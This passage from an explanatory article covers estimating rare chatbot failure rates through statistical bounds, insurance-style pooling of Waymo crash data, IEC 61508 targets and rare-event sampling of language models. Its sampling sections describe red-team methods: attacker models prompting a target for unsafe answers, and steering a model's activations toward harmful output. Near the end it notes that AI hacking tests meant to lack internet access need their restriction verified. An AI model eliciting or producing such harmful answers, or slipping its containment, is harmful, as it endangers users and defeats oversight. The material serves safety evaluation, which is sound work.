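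An upper bound depends on the amount of data, but it doesn't account for any other evidence. With the capture probability measured above, a new chatbot would need about 223,000 sessions without a recorded failure to pass at 95% confidence, even if the company had already built ten safe chatbots in the same way. The bound also covers only the sources of error included in its formula, so clustered failures or an unrepresentative test of reporting can make it too low.

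### Weighting sparse data against a group

A Bayesian estimate can use the record of similar systems. Insurers have long done this through credibility theory, which combines a customer's own claims with the average for a group:

**estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group rate**

The weight Z equals exposure ÷ (exposure + K), so it is between 0 and 1. K is large if each member's rate fluctuates a lot, and small if the members really differ from each other.

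Jang's insurance paper applies this to 648 crashes that Waymo reported in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026. The group rate is 5.6 crashes per million miles.

| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate | Z | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
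| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

The weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, so a city's own record gets half the weight only after that many miles. Austin had the highest crash rate, but its combined rate is the same as San Francisco's and Los Angeles's.

This may suit an insurer, whose errors in different cities partly cancel out, but it is less suitable for judging whether the cars are safe enough in Austin. If the crashes were independent, Austin's own data put its rate between 8 and 13, well above the combined 6.1. Austin's mileage is also uncertain, because Jang divided Waymo's total between the cities according to their share of all miles driven by the end of 2025. If Austin's share was growing, its recent mileage was higher than Jang's estimate and its crash rate lower.

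Jang also predicted crash rates for cities with no local data, giving more weight to data from cities with similar roads and traffic. The median predictions were 0.7 per million miles for Miami, 1.0 for Denver and 1.2 for Boston. All three medians are far below the lowest rate in the table, and the top of Denver's 95% range (3.9) is below the rates in three of the four cities.

The likely reason is that the formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. The version behind about 99% of the crashes is estimated to multiply the rate by about six. Including this effect would raise Boston's median to about 7, in line with the other cities.

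A prior estimate that is too low also pulls down the updated estimate when early crashes suggest a higher rate. In one of Jang's scenarios, Boston has three crashes in its first million miles, but the updated median is only 2.2 crashes per million miles. An evaluator should therefore test the method on cities with known rates, and set the margin from the top of the predicted range rather than the middle.

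Jang tested the models by predicting each city from the other three. Models that let rates differ between cities did much better than a model with a single rate. The data weren't enough to tell whether weighting cities by similarity helped, and Jang's simulations suggest that finding out would take about twelve cities.

Pooling also can't correct for unreported failures. If the users of every chatbot report only one failure in twenty, the group's recorded rate and each chatbot's own are both one-twentieth of their true values.

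### Failure-rate targets in IEC 61508

All these methods need a limit. The chatbot's evaluator chose one, but engineers who build industrial control systems can take theirs from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. They analyse what could happen if the system failed and assign it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems in continuous use, each level has a target range for the rate of dangerous failures. The last column shows the result of applying the rule of three to the top of each range.

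| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without a failure needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

The chatbot's limit is much looser than SIL 1. If a session lasts six minutes, 100 dangerous answers per million sessions is one per 1,000 hours, which is a hundred times the highest rate SIL 1 allows. The comparison is rough, because many customers will ignore a dangerous answer.

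These targets cover random failures, such as a worn-out component. The standard treats software faults as design errors and requires stricter development methods at higher levels instead of a measured failure rate. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this approach doesn't work for machine learning, because a trained model makes some mistakes even when every part works as designed. They propose giving the model a share of the budget for random dangerous failures. For example, if a SIL 2 system may have one dangerous failure per million hours and its hardware accounts for 0.4, the model may cause at most 0.6. Showing that the model meets this limit from operation alone would take five million hours without a failure.

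The standard recommends against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe, who worked for the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, think this applies to AI that changes a control system after a fault, not AI that does the controlling. Their reading is plausible because the standard describes AI as a way to forecast and correct faults.

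The main difficulty is showing that a model stays within its budget. Braband and Schäbe doubt that developers can collect enough failure-free hours, and want assessors to analyse the model itself. But their worked example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single number with a known distribution. Nobody can analyse a large language model this way. IEC 61508 can therefore help an evaluator set a budget and divide it between components, but it gives no practical way to show that a chatbot stays within it.

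### Provoking rare failures

Testers can also cause failures deliberately instead of waiting for customers to encounter them. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain testing needs around ten million runs to estimate a failure probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10%. Rare-event sampling needs far fewer because it concentrates on the runs most likely to fail, then corrects the estimate for oversampling them.

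One version is importance sampling, which Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied to language models. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

**weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version**

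If the unsafe version gives a certain dangerous answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence gets a weight of one hundredth of a failure. The average weight across all sampled answers, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. These estimates matched the results of brute-force testing but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Angell and colleagues also showed that testing each request only once can miss most of the requests that can produce a harmful answer. They gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model 313 harmful requests. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. When the model generated 10,000 random answers per request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests.

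Other methods don't need an unsafe version of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift computation towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

Wang and colleagues' method, SCARCE, divides a rare event into a series of less rare ones. A tester scores how close each run came to failing, keeps the closest 10%, generates new runs at least as close as those, and repeats the process. After five rounds, the runs represent an event with a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. At 20,000 runs per round, this takes about 100,000 runs instead of ten million. Older versions needed an expert to define the score, but SCARCE derives it from a neural network's internal representation of known failures and successes.

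Wang and colleagues tested SCARCE on attacks in which one language model generated messages meant to get unsafe answers from another. Its estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but those values were themselves uncertain by about 28%. Between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded, and the researchers got a rare failure rate only by multiplying the result by an assumed share of hostile users, such as one in 1,000. The test is therefore less convincing as evidence about behaviour that is rare in the model itself.

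Results from a small test can be used to forecast risk over a much larger number of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and used it to predict the highest probability in a larger set of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

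### Combining tests with incident records

These methods estimate how often a model fails on particular questions. To estimate how often it fails in use, the evaluator has to choose questions that represent what customers ask, for instance by drawing them at random from the logs.

Suppose the company samples 300 product-safety questions, and importance sampling gives an average failure probability of 0.05%. If 30,000 of every million sessions involve such questions, the chatbot should give about 15 dangerous answers per million sessions. If customers report 30% of dangerous answers, the list would contain 4.5 of those 15 failures on average, and two or fewer about 17% of the time. The two recorded failures are therefore compatible with both the sampling estimate and the test of reporting.

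If sampling had instead given 0.5%, the estimate would have been 150 per million, above the limit. The evaluator should then reject the chatbot or find the error in the sampling, even if the incident list is short. Searching for failures can also reveal how the model comes to fail, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out.

### How sampling can underestimate risk

Rare-event sampling can produce a precise estimate of the failure rate that is much too low when the sampler finds one group of failures and misses another (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*).

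Suppose test conditions follow a bell curve, and a system fails when conditions are more than four standard deviations above average or more than three below. A sampler that concentrates on the upper end will estimate about 32 failures per million. The true rate is about 1,380, because failures at the lower end are much more common. The sampler almost never generates a case there, so its results look consistent and more runs don't help. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting methods, which include SCARCE, can have the same problem.

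One proposal is to learn a region that contains every failure, so that mistakes make the estimated failure rate too high instead of too low. This works only if making conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a success, which may be true of the distance between two cars but is unlikely to be true of the wording of a question.

SCARCE's statistical guarantee limits how far it can overestimate a probability, but setting a safety margin requires a limit on underestimation. With 95% confidence, its estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. An estimate of 40 per million thus implies a true rate of at least 2 per million, but sets no maximum. Wang and colleagues write in their appendix that the reported probability is a valid upper bound, but this doesn't follow from the guarantee.

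SCARCE's estimates were also too low when the researchers applied it to a new style of attack without adjusting it. SCARCE uses labelled examples to measure how well its score matches real failures. With examples from the old attacks, its estimates were about 0.6 times the target. With examples from the new attacks, they were within about 4% of the target at the higher of the two assumed shares of hostile users. The test with planted failures has the same weakness.

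Sampling many answers to each question doesn't help if the sample lacks the questions that draw dangerous answers. Suppose one product-safety question in 1,000 mentions an obscure brand, and the chatbot answers half of these dangerously. These questions alone would cause 15 failures per million sessions, but a sample of 300 product-safety questions has a 74% chance of including none of them. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording of a question could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

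Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. New users or new kinds of attack can break that assumption. Even when it held, their forecasting method underestimated the probability for the most dangerous query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

Some samplers find no failures and so estimate a rate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied this in small language models, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They suggest that audits of catastrophic risks may do better with a method that tends to overestimate. In their tests, the most accurate method changed when they penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

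The methods are more reliable when testers can cover all the relevant conditions. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) estimated how often a neural network would fail to detect a runway in simulated images. They varied only the aircraft's distance from the runway and its angle of approach, and weighted each failure by how likely those conditions were. At the time, the method was supplementing the US certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Testers can't cover everything a chatbot's customers might type, so sampling is better at showing that a chatbot is too dangerous than that it is safe.

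### When to restrict deployment instead

An evaluator should refuse to give a failure rate if the exposure is unknown, if nothing puts a lower bound on the capture probability, or if the people who keep the record couldn't recognise the failures that matter. They should also refuse if the limit is so low that no feasible test could show whether the failure rate is below it. Mengesha and colleagues allow estimates that span up to a hundredfold range, but for a safety decision even a tenfold range is too wide if the limit falls inside it.

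When the evidence is too weak to support a number, the company can still run the system in a limited trial while it collects the missing evidence. Suppose the evaluator has only the assumed capture probability of 5% and the bound of 126 per million, and will accept about five dangerous answers during the trial. The company can run 40,000 sessions and have staff search every one. If planted failures show that staff catch at least 80% of dangerous answers, and staff find no real ones, the new upper bound is 94 per million, just below the limit. Staff should also warn any customer who received a dangerous answer.

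The company could instead send product-safety questions to a person. If all the failures come from these questions and a filter diverts 90% of them, the bound of 126 falls to about 13. This assumes the filter works equally well on the questions the chatbot gets wrong, but both may mishandle a strangely worded question.

Requiring human approval for each risky action or cutting off internet access is a suitable restriction for an AI agent that could do irreversible damage. Someone then has to verify that the restriction is in force. Anthropic's hacking tests, for example, were supposed to have no internet access.

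### What an excessive margin costs

A wider margin can reduce safety, because people use something else when an evaluator rejects a system. Suppose the chatbot gives 7 dangerous answers per million sessions, while the telephone staff it would replace give 60 per million calls. An evaluator who rejects the chatbot because the upper bound on its rate is 126 per million causes 53 more dangerous answers per million customers. The evaluator couldn't have known this from the incident list, but could have compared the chatbot with the staff instead of with a fixed limit.

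For example, at the rates Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have had about 140 more police-reportable crashes than Waymo's driverless cars over the same 50 million miles.

Parulekar and Liu mention that overestimates also cause false alarms and misdirect auditing effort. A company that has to investigate 50 systems with exaggerated failure rates will have less time for the one that is really dangerous.

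Margins can become excessive without anyone intending it. Suppose the support team doubles the failure count to be cautious, the statistician calculates an upper bound from the doubled count, and a manager halves the limit. Each precaution seems reasonable, but with all three in place, a system may be rejected that would have passed with any one of them. The support team should pass on its actual count and the manager should leave the limit alone, so that the evaluator allows for each source of error once.

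If a margin depends only on the number of recorded failures, a company also has an incentive to hide the complaint button. Dividing by a measured capture probability removes much of that incentive. Suppose the company makes reporting easier, so that volunteers report 24 of the 40 planted answers instead of 12, and recorded failures rise from two to four. At 95% joint confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate falls from 44 to 24 per million.
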